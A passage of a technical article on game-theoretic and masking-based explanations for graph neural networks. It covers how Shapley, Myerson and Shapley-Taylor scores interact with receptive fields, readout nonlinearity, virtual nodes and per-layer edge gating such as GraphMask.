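$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

In the toll example, the segments receive 30, 45 and 15. The Shapley-Taylor index for pairs similarly divides each interaction of three or more nodes equally among the pairs of those nodes. So if every set containing both $i$ and $j$ has zero interaction, the pair's score is also zero.

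### Why interactions stay within a receptive field

Muschalik and colleagues assume that the explainer uses feature masking and that the pooling step and output layer are linear. A network meets the linearity assumption if, for example, it adds or averages the final node vectors and applies a single linear layer. For classification, they explain the logit rather than the probability. The message-passing layers can be non-linear in any way.

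The proof begins with a single node's final vector. Masking nodes outside its receptive field leaves this vector unchanged.

Suppose a set $S$ includes a node $j$ outside the receptive field of node $i$. The subsets of $S$ in the formula for $m(S)$ can be paired so that the two subsets in each pair differ only in whether they include $j$. Node $i$'s final vector is the same for both, but their terms have opposite signs, so they cancel. The interaction of $S$ is therefore zero for node $i$'s vector.

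If pooling and the output layer are linear, the interaction of $S$ in the prediction for the whole graph is a weighted sum of its interactions in the individual node vectors. If no receptive field contains all of $S$, every term in that sum is zero.

Two nodes in the same receptive field are each at most $L$ hops from its centre, so they are at most $2L$ hops apart. Nodes further apart than that cannot interact. In a three-layer network, a signal can travel only three hops, but the limit is six because signals from both nodes can reach a node halfway between them. An explainer that considers only partners within $L$ hops of a node, as SubgraphX does, can therefore miss real interactions in a graph-level prediction.

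The limit of $2L$ hops between pairs doesn't fully determine which larger sets can interact. Suppose a one-layer network runs on a ring of six nodes. Nodes 1, 3 and 5 are two hops from one another, so each pair can interact. But no node has all three within one hop, so the three-way interaction is zero.

In one of the paper's examples, a molecule with a benzene ring (six carbon atoms), the largest positive interaction was among all six atoms of the ring. The theorem implies that the network had at least three layers, because opposite atoms in the ring are three hops apart. Yet two-layer networks were almost as good at detecting benzene rings. With the GIN architecture, accuracy was 90.5% with two layers and 90.8% with three. The two-layer network must have used smaller, overlapping groups of atoms, so an explanation that attributed a six-way interaction to it would be wrong.

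This limit holds even if the explainer is not given $L$. For nodes $i$ and $j$ more than $2L$ hops apart, the difference $\delta_{ij}(T)$ that the Shapley-Taylor index averages is zero for every coalition $T$, so even an estimate from a small random sample of coalitions is exactly zero. The limit applies only to joint effects. Each node can still affect the prediction by itself because it lies in its own receptive field.

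### GraphSHAP-IQ

Muschalik and colleagues use the theorem to avoid unnecessary queries. Their algorithm, GraphSHAP-IQ, works as follows:

1. It finds every node's receptive field and lists all subsets of these fields.
2. It queries the model once for each subset on the list, with all other nodes masked.
3. It calculates the interaction of each subset from these outputs.
4. It converts the interactions into Shapley values or scores for groups of nodes.

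The list already includes every subset of each set on it, so no further queries are needed. The results are exact. On the path 1-2-3-4-5 with one layer, the list has 16 of the 32 subsets. On a path of 30 nodes, it has 116 of about a billion. The method needs access only to the model's outputs, but its user must also know the number of layers and have a guarantee that the readout is linear, which an outsider may not have.

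For a molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 queries instead of about a billion. Based on the scores, the model relied mainly on interactions within the nitro groups, not on the nitrogen atoms by themselves. The table shows roughly how many times fewer queries the algorithm needed on four datasets.

| Dataset | Average number of nodes | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
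| Benzene | 20.6 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| COX2 | 41.2 | 1 billion | 100 million | 1 million |

PROTEINS and COX2 have graphs of similar size, but those in PROTEINS are about four times as dense, so each receptive field covers more of the graph. The researchers used an upper bound on the number of queries for fields so large that an exact count would have exceeded about eight million. Some of these savings are therefore for calculations that would still be too large to run.

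The number of queries GraphSHAP-IQ needs grows at most linearly with the size of the graph if the receptive fields stay the same size, but it doubles with each node added to the largest field. If every node has three neighbours and there are no rings, a field contains 4 nodes with one layer, 10 with two and 22 with three, which gives 16, 1,024 and about 4.2 million subsets. Once a field covers the whole graph, GraphSHAP-IQ has to query every subset of the graph's nodes, just as an exhaustive calculation does.

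An approximate version handles such cases by calculating interactions only up to a chosen size and assigning what is left over to whole receptive fields. It outperformed general-purpose estimators when small groups accounted for most of the interactions. The researchers also set all impossible interactions to zero in existing estimators, which improved all of them except permutation sampling. Permutation sampling adds nodes in random orders and computes the differences $\delta_{ij}(T)$ directly, so it already gets exact zeros for these interactions.

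L-Shapley, a simpler method, computes a node's Shapley value using only coalitions from its neighbourhood. Muschalik and colleagues prove that a radius of $L$ hops is enough to explain one node's final vector. Under their assumptions, a radius of $2L$ hops is enough for a graph-level prediction, although they state that it requires the whole graph. No node further away can change what the node being explained adds to a coalition. In small molecules, a neighbourhood of this size may still include every atom.

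### An example on five nodes

The toy network in earlier examples only adds numbers, so under feature masking it has no interactions at all. A small change makes it non-linear. Let the path 1-2-3-4-5 have a feature of 1 at every node, and let a one-layer network give each node the output

$$\max(0,\ \text{sum over the node and its neighbours} - 1).$$

The readout adds up these outputs. The two end nodes each output 1 and the three middle nodes each output 2, for a total of 8. The baseline for masking is zero because masking with the average feature, which is 1, would change nothing.

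| Sets of nodes | Interaction under feature masking | Interaction under node deletion |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5} | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {3, 5} | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 4, 5} | −1 | 0 |
| All others | 0 | 0 |

Any two nodes in a set with a non-zero interaction are at most two hops apart, as the theorem requires for one layer. Dividing each interaction equally among the nodes in its set gives the Shapley values. Doing the same after applying Myerson's rule for disconnected coalitions gives the Myerson values.

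| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, feature masking | 7/6 | 11/6 | 2 | 11/6 | 7/6 |
| Myerson value, feature masking | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value, node deletion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Myerson value, node deletion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The difference comes from the coalition {1, 3}. If the explainer masks node 2, that node still receives a 1 from each of nodes 1 and 3, and it passes 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1 to the readout. So nodes 1 and 3 have a joint effect even though node 2 contributes no feature of its own. If the explainer deletes node 2, nothing can combine the two signals and the output is 0. The Myerson value also sets the joint effect to 0, because it treats nodes 1 and 3 as separate pieces.

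All four calculations agree that nodes 1, 2 and 3 together produce 4. Under masking, however, one unit of their joint output appears even without node 2's feature, so nodes 1 and 3 share it. Under deletion, that unit also requires node 2 to be present, so all three nodes share it. Masking therefore gives 1/6 more to each of nodes 1 and 3 than deletion does, and 1/3 less to node 2. The same happens for nodes 2, 3 and 4 and for nodes 3, 4 and 5, with the middle node losing 1/3 each time. In total, the changes cancel out at node 3, raise nodes 1 and 5 by 1/6 each and lower nodes 2 and 4 by 1/6 each.

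Both sets of Shapley values are correct. They differ because only the deletion values include a node's contribution as a relay. The Myerson value under masking is harder to justify. It ignores an output that the model produces on {1, 3}, and it matches the deletion scores here only because a masked node next to a single unmasked one happens to output 0.

Combining masking with Myerson's rule can cause a worse problem in graphs with rings. Suppose six nodes form a ring, the network has one layer, and the explainer masks node 2. Nodes 1 and 3 still have a joint effect through node 2. Myerson's rule counts that effect only if unmasked nodes connect the two, which they can do through nodes 4, 5 and 6. Adding node 6 to the coalition {1, 3, 4, 5} completes this path, so the rule starts counting an effect in which node 6 plays no part. Node 6 is three hops from node 3, so the rule has created a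 joint effect beyond the network's limit. This can't happen in a graph without rings, because the only path between two nodes in a receptive field stays inside that field.

### When the Myerson and Shapley values coincide

The agreement under node deletion is no accident. With an additive readout, the output is a sum of one term per node, and no message crosses between the components of a disconnected coalition. So the output on the coalition is already the sum of the outputs on its components:

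$$f(T) = \sum_{R \in \zeta(T)} f(R) = f|_E(T)$$

Myerson's modified game is then the same as the original game, so the Myerson value equals the Shapley value and the Myerson-Taylor index equals the Shapley-Taylor index. Shan and Chu state more generally that a game splits into its components in this way exactly when every disconnected set has a Möbius interaction of zero, whether or not the graph has rings.

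The receptive-field argument also holds under deletion if the readout is additive and deletions outside a node's receptive field don't change its final vector. In such a network, treating a connected component as one freely sharing group doesn't distort the scores, because the queries show no interactions between distant nodes.

The assumption does require extra queries. On a path of 30 nodes with one layer, only sets of up to three consecutive nodes can have an interaction, and there are 87 of these. An explainer that uses Myerson's rule but isn't given the number of layers would need to query all 465 connected sets for an exact answer, although the other 378 queries provide no new information.

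MAGE's use of connected components reduces the number of queries, as Bui and colleagues say. Muschalik and colleagues say that it makes no difference on their datasets, because those graphs have no isolated parts. But Myerson's rule applies to the components of each coalition, and a connected graph has many disconnected coalitions. Knowing $L$ would reduce the number of queries further.

Bui and colleagues found in a test that MAGE worked better with Myerson-Taylor than with Shapley-Taylor. Given the equality, if the readout had been additive and both versions deleted nodes, the two indices would have used identical numbers and there would have been no real difference. So the readout was probably not additive, and the better score probably came from replacing some of the model's outputs with sums that the model did not produce. This may have helped because the replaced outputs came from disconnected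 fragments unlike the training data. But then finding the expected motif more often is not evidence that Myerson-Taylor describes the model's output more accurately.

### Bias, averaging and degree normalisation

Some common design choices break the equality or widen the limit. One is a bias in the output layer, a constant that the network adds once to each graph's prediction. Myerson's rule instead counts it once per component. With a bias of 1, the Myerson values in the five-node example become 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 1.5. The two end nodes share the whole bias only because of their position. The Shapley values stay at 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 if the output on an empty graph is also 1.

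Subtracting the bias from every output solves this. Shan and Chu, like most game theorists, assume that an empty coalition has a value of zero. If a model doesn't accept empty graphs, three queries on two non-adjacent nodes can recover the bias, since $f(\{i\}) + f(\{j\}) - f(\{i,j\})$ equals the bias when the readout is otherwise additive. A bias inside the message-passing layers doesn't cause this problem, because it is part of a particular node's output and disappears when the explainer deletes that node.

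With mean pooling, the limit on which nodes can interact holds when features are masked but can fail when nodes are deleted. Masking leaves the number of nodes the same, so the mean is the sum divided by a constant. Deletion changes that number, so even an isolated node can lower the average. With mean pooling in the five-node example, the output is 1 on nodes 1 and 2 but 2/3 on nodes 1, 2 and 5. The interaction of {1, 2, 5} is −1/3, although node 5 is three hops from node 2 and no message passes between them. If a linear layer without bias follows the pooling, multiplying each output by the number of nodes in the coalition turns the mean back into a sum, but the scores then explain the total instead of the average.

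Because a GCN scales messages by node degree, a node can affect others beyond the distance limit. A GCN divides each message by the square root of the product of the sender's and receiver's degrees, where a node's degree is its number of neighbours plus one for itself. On the path 1-2-3, the message from node 2 to node 1 has a weight of $1/\sqrt{3 \times 2} \approx 0.41$. Deleting node 3 lowers node 2's degree, so the weight rises to $1/\sqrt{2 \times 2} = 0.5$. Node 3 therefore affects node 1's final vector in a one-layer network, even though it is two hops away and sends node 1 no message.

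With more layers, the effect still adds only one hop. Messages arrive from up to $L$ hops away, and the furthest sender's degree depends on nodes $L + 1$ hops away, so two nodes can interact when they are up to $2L + 2$ hops apart. The limit remains $2L$ under feature masking, which doesn't change any degrees. With an additive readout, the Myerson and Shapley values also remain equal under deletion, because a node's degree depends only on its own component.

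### Later work on the mismatch

The theorem in Muschalik and colleagues comes closest to answering the question that Bui and colleagues left open, at least for linear readouts. The Muschalik paper doesn't present it that way. It discusses MAGE as a related method and points out that MAGE's sampling doesn't use the GNN's structure.

Two papers from 2026 bring message passing into game-based explanations in other ways. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) train a substitute model to predict the GNN's output on any coalition. The substitute is a tensor network with one small table of numbers per node, linked along the edges of the input graph. Interactions between distant nodes must pass through the links between them, and each link has limited capacity. Training requires only queries to the GNN, and the Shapley values can then be computed from the substitute without further queries.

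This design makes complicated long-range interactions harder to represent, but it sets no maximum number of hops and doesn't use $L$. It resembles how GNNs behave within their range, where how much two parts of a graph interact depends on how many walks cross the boundary between them. On small molecules, the Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact values (1 means that the scores are in the same proportions). The similarity for pairs was about 0.96 to 0.97.

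The method is slow for a single explanation. On 20 molecules of up to 20 atoms, it took 198 seconds on average, compared with 12 for GraphSHAP-IQ. It was faster than GraphSHAP-IQ for many explanations of the same molecule, taking 301 seconds for 50 of them compared with 579. Heidari and Rabusseau let the user choose between masking and deletion and between Shapley and Myerson values. The ring example shows that these choices depend on each other.

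The explainer in *FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weakens one message in one layer at a time and records how much the GNN's output changes. It keeps the edges that carried the most influential messages and divides credit among their nodes. To calculate the value of a coalition of these nodes, it multiplies the GNN's output on the coalition by a factor that grows with the influence of the messages along the coalition's edges.

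This method requires access to the network's internals, and it loses some of the detail about layers because it sums each edge's influence over the layers where it was important. Since a coalition's worth is no longer the model's output, the scores no longer divide up the prediction. Feng and colleagues criticise GraphEXT, which only queries the model, for being disconnected from the model's "actual reasoning process", which is a complaint about mechanistic faithfulness. With an additive readout, an explainer that only deletes nodes and compares outputs can measure their joint effects correctly, whatever happens between the layers.

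## When the readout combines distant nodes

The limit of $2L$ hops on joint effects holds only if the pooling step and the output layer are linear. Many networks end with a nonlinear step, such as a small neural network or a conversion to probabilities. Two nodes can then have a joint effect on the prediction even if their signals never reach the same node.

### How a readout creates joint effects

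Suppose each node $v$ ends with a single number $z_v$, and the output is $g(s)$, where $s$ is the sum of these numbers. Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Virtual Nodes*, measure how strongly a network combines two nodes by the largest second derivative of its output with respect to their features. For this simple network, with one feature $x_i$ per node, the second derivative has two parts:

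$$\frac{\partial^2 g(s)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = g'(s)\sum_v \frac{\partial^2 z_v}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} \;+\; g''(s)\left(\sum_v \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_i}\right)\left(\sum_v \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

The part with $g'(s)$ comes from message passing, and it is zero if no receptive field contains both nodes. The part with $g''(s)$ comes from the readout. It multiplies the two nodes' separate effects on the total by the curvature of $g$, so it requires no messages between them. A linear readout has no curvature, so only the message-passing part remains.

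The usual conversion from a logit to a probability is nonlinear. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, too far apart for any receptive field to contain atoms from both, and each group adds 2 to the logit for "mutagenic". The table shows the probability for three starting logits.

| Logit without either group | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Joint effect on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
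| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

The joint effect on the logit is zero in every row. On the probability scale, the same two groups seem to reinforce each other, act independently or duplicate each other, depending on what the rest of the molecule contributes. Muschalik and colleagues explain logits because contributions add up on that scale.

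GStarX explains probabilities, so its scores can include joint effects of this kind even when the network's output layer is linear. This is easy to fix with only black-box access, by explaining the difference between two classes' logits instead. With two classes, that difference is $\log(p/(1-p))$, and with more classes it is the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. The conversion fails only if the model returns probabilities rounded to 0 or 1.

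Other non-linear readouts are harder to undo. Max pooling keeps only the largest node value. If two distant nodes both end with the value 1 and the rest with 0, the output is 1 with either node alone or with both together. Their joint effect is −1, because each makes the other redundant. A perceptron, a small neural network with a non-linear step between its layers, can combine the pooled values in much more complicated ways, and an outsider has no formula for reversing it.

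### Linear and perceptron readouts compared

Muschalik and colleagues looked for these effects in two-layer GCNs trained on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. One GCN used a linear readout and the other used a two-layer perceptron as its readout. The two performed about equally well.

With the linear readout, all the Möbius interactions stayed within receptive fields, as the theorem requires. With the perceptron, the interactions were substantially different, and some involved sets of atoms that no single receptive field contains. The scores for single atoms and pairs were still similar for both networks and highlighted the nitro group, which suggests that both had learned the right chemistry.

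The interactions outside the receptive fields can only come from the perceptron. Differences inside the receptive fields are harder to interpret, because the two networks were trained separately and their message-passing layers may have learned different things.

The simpler scores probably changed so little for two reasons. First, the pair score in this comparison gives each pair within a group of $s$ nodes $1/(s-1)$ of the group's interaction. An interaction among ten atoms therefore adds only a ninth of its size to each pair, and positive and negative interactions can cancel out. Second, a nitro group fits inside one receptive field of a two-layer network, so a good prediction on this dataset doesn't require combining distant atoms.

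This is one illustrated comparison, on one dataset and one architecture, and it doesn't measure how much of the output came from interactions outside the receptive fields. It shows that a trained network can have such interactions, but not that scores for single nodes and pairs are generally unaffected by them.

Muschalik and colleagues warn that many Shapley-based explainers implicitly assume that interactions outside the receptive fields are negligible, and that users should check this assumption carefully when the readout is non-linear. They name SubgraphX, GStarX, MAGE and SAME, another explainer that scores whole subgraphs. The warning applies most directly to SubgraphX and SAME, which only consider partners within $L$ hops. GStarX and MAGE have no such cutoff, but they discard the joint effects of nodes in separate components, whatever the distance between them, which causes a different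 error.

Linear readouts are common, which limits how often the problem arises. Muschalik and colleagues describe them as the norm in GNN benchmarks and report that their own networks, all with linear readouts, were about as accurate as published ones.

### Signals at both ends of a path

A small example shows how large the error can be. On the path 1-2-3-4-5, let nodes 1 and 5 have a feature of 1 and the other three a feature of 0. The network has one layer, in which each node splits its feature equally among itself and its neighbours. The readout adds up the final values and returns

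$$\max(0,\ \text{total} - 1).$$

Node 1 keeps 1/2 and sends 1/2 to node 2, and node 5 does the same with node 4. These four values sum to 2, so the output is 1. No node receives a signal from both ends.

Splitting a feature doesn't change the total. If the explainer deletes node 2, node 1 has no neighbours left and keeps its whole feature, so the total is still 2. Deleting any or all of the three middle nodes leaves the output at 1, while deleting either end node lowers it to 0. The output therefore depends only on whether both end nodes are present.

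Myerson's rule instead divides the coalition {1, 2, 4, 5} into {1, 2} and {4, 5}. Each piece has a total of 1 and an output of 0, so the coalition is worth 0, although the network outputs 1 on it. Only the complete path joins the two ends, so in the modified game all five nodes seem necessary.

| Rule | Each end node | Each middle node | Pair {1, 5} | Each of the other nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
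| Shapley, and Shapley-Taylor for pairs | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Myerson, and Myerson-Taylor for pairs | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

The Myerson value gives 60% of the credit to nodes that have no effect on the output. The Myerson-Taylor index gives the pair {2, 3} as much credit as the pair {1, 5}, which produces the entire output.

The size of the error depends on how many nodes lie between the two signals and how many routes connect them. On a path of 30 nodes, the 28 middle nodes would receive 93% of the credit. On a ring of six nodes with the signals opposite each other, the four other nodes would receive only a third, because either side of the ring can connect the two signals. If the two signal nodes are neighbours, there is no error.

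An explainer like MAGE, which searches for connected motifs, would pass the error on to its user. With a limit of three nodes, the runs 1-2-3, 2-3-4 and 3-4-5 would all score 3/10, so it might well return 2-3-4, whose nodes are all irrelevant. Switching to the Shapley-Taylor index wouldn't fix this by itself, because only the pair {1, 5} gets any credit under that index, and the only connected motif containing both nodes is the whole path. The explainer would also have to allow disconnected motifs.

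Restricting the explanation to receptive fields doesn't help either. L-Shapley with a radius of two hops, which is enough for a one-layer network with a linear readout, never tests nodes 1 and 5 together when it scores either of them. All five nodes get a score of zero. GraphSHAP-IQ, if applied to this network despite its non-linear readout, would query only subsets of {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}. The network outputs 0 on all of them, so every interaction would also be zero. In both cases, the scores add up to 0 but the network's output is 1, so a user could at least see that something is missing.

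The component rule attributes the joint effect to nodes that play no part in it, while the layer limit misses a real one. A graph-level explanation can follow every message-passing layer and still be wrong if it leaves out the readout, which can combine all the nodes at once.

Some real tasks resemble this example. The FluorideCarbonyl dataset, which Muschalik and colleagues use, labels a molecule positive if it contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom). The two can be far apart, and the atoms between them don't affect the label.

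Such a task doesn't require a non-linear readout, though. On the path, a linear readout could return the total minus 1.5 as its logit and predict "positive" whenever the logit is above zero. A positive prediction would again require both end nodes, but each would add 1 to the logit independently of the other. Whether the two nodes interact therefore depends on whether the explanation is about the logit or the class.

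The example is also extreme, because each signal is useless without the other. Bui and colleagues tested MAGE on artificial graphs that can contain both a house and a grid in different places. With a GIN, it scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure of how well it separates and recovers the motifs, compared with 0.825 for the next-best method. The component rule evidently doesn't prevent an explainer from finding two separate motifs when each is a connected group with its own effect. The greater risk is that the explainer will assign the wrong credit to their combined effect.

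### Avoiding unfamiliar inputs

A good argument for the component rule is still that it avoids running the GNN on unfamiliar fragments. The Shapley value in the example relies on the network's output for two isolated nodes. The toy network is designed to handle this input correctly, but a GNN trained on whole molecules might return almost anything for two loose atoms. A Shapley value computed from such outputs could be as misleading as the Myerson value.

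However, skipping the query leaves it unknown what the network does when both signals are present. The component rule estimates that output by adding the outputs for the separate pieces, which gives the wrong answer in the example. Zhang and colleagues justify giving disconnected coalitions no weight by treating their members as players without a communication channel, but a non-linear readout is such a channel.

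Feature masking can sometimes avoid the dilemma. In the example, the middle nodes already have a feature of 0, so masking them with zero leaves the input unchanged. The coalition {1, 5} is then the original graph rather than an artificial input, and the output is 1. This works only when the baseline is realistic, and masking still can't test whether the network needs the middle nodes to relay information.

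Another option is to apply the component rule to a different graph. Bui and colleagues point out that on a complete graph, where every node neighbours every other, the Myerson-Taylor index equals the Shapley-Taylor index. If a readout lets all the nodes interact, the complete graph is a better guide than the molecule's bonds to which nodes can cooperate. But no coalition on a complete graph is disconnected, so the rule no longer prevents unfamiliar inputs from reaching the network.

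### Virtual nodes and graph transformers

Some architectures connect distant nodes before the readout, for example by adding a virtual node with an edge to every other node in the graph. In each layer, the virtual node collects messages from all the others and sends its own vector back. Southern and colleagues note that any two nodes are then at most two hops apart, so with two or more layers every node's receptive field contains the whole graph.

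A virtual node removes the layer limit even if the readout is linear. Every group of nodes can interact, so GraphSHAP-IQ no longer saves any queries. The virtual node also breaks the component rule, because it connects coalitions that are disconnected in the input graph. The output on such a coalition is generally no longer the sum of the outputs on its pieces.

Southern and colleagues prove that if a virtual node averages the vectors it receives, all nodes more than two hops from a given node have the same influence on that node over two layers, meaning that a small change to any of their vectors has the same effect on it. An explanation that gave less credit to a node ten hops away than to one three hops away would describe a difference that doesn't exist in the virtual-node channel. Ordinary messages between neighbours can still create such a difference over more layers.

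A route between two nodes doesn't guarantee a strong joint effect. Southern and colleagues relate the strength to commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes from one node to the other and back. They show that a network with bounded weights needs at least one layer for every eight steps of commute time to compute some functions that strongly combine two nodes. Adding a virtual node shortens the average commute time in many real graphs, including small molecules, but how much depends on the graph.

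*Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) describes a task on which a virtual node hardly helps. Oversquashing is the loss of information when a network compresses signals from many nodes into one vector of fixed size. Information in these graphs must already pass through central nodes, and a virtual node only adds a similar bottleneck. GCNs struggled with or without a virtual node, while graph transformers succeeded. A global channel therefore does not guarantee that distant nodes interact strongly, so an explainer still has to measure the effect.

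Graph transformers use attention, in which each node computes a weight for every other node and takes the weighted sum of their vectors. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025) describes transformers as GNNs that operate on a fully connected graph. Conversely, an ordinary GNN that uses attention is a transformer whose attention weights are zero between nodes that are not neighbours. With global attention, every node can receive information from every other node in a single layer. Some designs, such as GPS, add global attention to ordinary message passing in each layer, so information also travels along the graph's edges.

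In these models, the number of layers does not determine which nodes can interact. Deletion is also harder to interpret because many graph transformers rely on positional encodings, numbers that describe a node's place in the graph. Deleting one node can change these numbers for the others, so the output may change even if the deleted node's own features were irrelevant.

There is little evidence so far on how much this matters for explanations. Heidari and Rabusseau tested their substitute model, whose parts are linked along the edges of the input graph, on a graph transformer similar to Graphormer. On six molecules from Mutagenicity, the substitute accounted for about 52% of the variation in the transformer's output across coalitions held out from training, compared with more than 90% for GINs. They attribute the poorer fit to global attention. This is plausible, but they didn't test a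 substitute with a different structure on the same transformer, so the transformer's output may simply have been harder to approximate, whatever the substitute's structure.

The Shapley values for single nodes remained fairly accurate, with an average cosine similarity to the exact values of 0.801 before tuning and 0.915 after. Heidari and Rabusseau suggest that their approach can still work when a transformer has learned local structure from its data. Something similar may explain Myerson-Taylor's good results on a vision transformer in the experiment by Bui and colleagues. Neighbouring patches of a photograph often show the same object, so a rule based on adjacency can fit what the model has learned even if it doesn't fit the architecture.

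## Scoring each edge separately in every layer

Shapley values, Myerson values and GNNExplainer's masks describe parts of the input graph. Another way to respect the layers is to explain the computation graph, where every input edge has a separate copy, called a layer edge, in each layer. Scoring layer edges can reveal activity inside the network that a single score per input edge hides.

### Messages that cancel out

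Suppose a graph has two nodes, $u$ with feature 3 and $v$ with feature 2, and one directed edge from $u$ to $v$. The network has two layers. Layer 1 adds the value of any incoming neighbour to each node's own value, and layer 2 subtracts it. Node $u$ has no incoming edge, so it stays at 3. Node $v$ goes from 2 to 5 and back to 2.

| Messages from $u$ to $v$ that remain | $v$ after layer 1 | Output at $v$ |
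|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 2 |
| Layer 1 only | 5 | 5 |
| Layer 2 only | 2 | −1 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |

Blocking the layer-1 message lowers the output by 3 and blocking the layer-2 message raises it by 3, so the messages contribute +3 and −3. Deleting the edge blocks both messages and leaves the output unchanged, so the edge scores zero. A mask that uses the same weight $w$ in both layers has the same problem, because the output is $2 + 3w - 3w = 2$ for every $w$. GNNExplainer's penalty on large masks would then push the weight to zero.

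The score of zero is functionally faithful, since the output doesn't depend on the edge, but it isn't mechanistically faithful, because the network sends two large messages along the edge. If a developer removed the second layer, the output would depend on the edge. Someone who can only query the model can't discover this, because the output is 2 whatever feature $u$ has, and a network that subtracted first and added second would give the same outputs.

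### GraphMask

GraphMask decides separately for each layer edge whether the network needs its message. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, introduced it to study how language-processing models use graphs such as syntax trees. Each message $m_{uv}^{k}$ from node $u$ to node $v$ in layer $k$ has a gate $z_{uv}^{k}$:

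$$\tilde m_{uv}^{k} = z_{uv}^{k}\, m_{uv}^{k} + (1 - z_{uv}^{k})\, b^{k}$$

GraphMask passes a message unchanged if its gate is 1 and replaces it with a learned vector $b^k$ if its gate is 0. Every dropped message in the layer gets the same vector. GraphMask replaces messages instead of deleting them because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when most of their messages disappear. Some messages may matter only because they keep the number of messages normal.

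A small neural network sets the gates. For each message, its input is the message itself and the current vectors of the two nodes. Training adjusts this small network and the replacement vectors but leaves the GNN unchanged. The goal is to keep as few gates open as possible while the output stays within a tolerance $\beta$ of the original:

$$\min \sum_{k}\sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf{1}[z_{uv}^{k} \neq 0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big[f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)\big] \le \beta$$

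Here $G_S$ is the set of subgraphs that remain, one per layer, and $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The number of open gates changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. During training, GraphMask therefore draws the gates at random from a distribution that can produce exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything between, and penalises the expected number of open gates. In the experiments, the final scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1.

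The same gate network handles every graph in the dataset, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues call amortisation. The alternative is to fit a new mask to each example, as GNNExplainer does. They argue that this causes hindsight bias because the optimiser has access to the prediction, so it can find a few messages that happen to reproduce it even if the GNN originally relied on many others. The gate network receives only the information available to the GNN when it computes the message, not the final prediction.

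They tested this on star-shaped graphs with coloured edges, where a one-layer GNN had to decide whether one colour was more common than another. The GNN has to count every edge of both colours, so a faithful explanation should keep all of those edges.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient set of edges | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
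| GraphMask fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask with amortisation | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Integrated gradients averages an edge's gradient as its message increases from zero to full strength. The first three methods often kept just one edge of the more common colour, because one edge of that colour and none of the other is enough for the right answer. The experiment is good evidence for amortisation, but it used only one layer, so it couldn't test whether GraphMask separates the layers correctly.

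A second experiment used a three-layer GNN that answers questions using several documents. Its nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities. GraphMask kept 27% of the messages, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. The next table shows the share of its total score that each method gave each layer, alongside how well the model did without that layer's messages. GNNExplainer normally gives an edge one weight for all layers, so the researchers must have used a version with separate weights.

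| Layer | Accuracy without its messages | GraphMask | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 33.1% | 51.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| Middle | 41.6% | 28.8% | 11.9% | 33.0% |
| Top | 52.0% | 19.6% | 83.8% | 55.7% |

GraphMask ranked the layers in the same order as the accuracy losses, while the other two methods reversed that order. GNNExplainer could usually reproduce a prediction by keeping only top-layer edges that pointed to the predicted answer. GraphMask without amortisation made a similar mistake, with 91% of its retained edges in the top layer.

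The accuracy losses are an imperfect standard, however. Accuracy was 45.2% after removing all the messages that GraphMask had kept, in every layer, but only 33.1% after dropping just the bottom layer. The first test probably used the learned replacements and the second probably didn't. If so, the loss from dropping a layer reflects both how much the GNN depends on the messages' content and how much their absence disrupts it.

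Scoring each layer separately revealed a pattern that one score per edge would have obscured. The graph includes "complement" edges, which join mentions that have no other connection. GraphMask kept many of these in the bottom layer and none in the other two. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that the model first uses them to gather general context and then relies on more specific links, such as matching names.

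They also examined two models that identify who did what to whom in a sentence. GraphMask kept 4% of the messages in one and 16% in the other, and F1 fell by less than one point in each. These models already had gates, which scale each message by a number between 0 and 1. Dropping the 42% of messages with the lowest gate values lowered F1 by 16.1 points, so access to a network's internal numbers isn't enough to identify the important messages.

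GraphMask would not find the two messages in the cancelling example. Blocking both leaves the output at 2 for any features, so the smallest set of messages that preserves the output is empty. Amortisation doesn't help, because the messages cancel on every input. A method would have to test each message by itself to find them.

### Layerwise occlusion and gradients

He, Mishne and colleagues analyse two simpler methods that do this. Layerwise occlusion removes one layer edge, runs the network and records the drop in the output. Layerwise gradients give each layer edge a weight $\omega$ and calculate how fast the output changes with that weight at $\omega = 1$. For a message from node $i$ to node $j$ in layer $\ell$, the gradient of the output $z_v$ is

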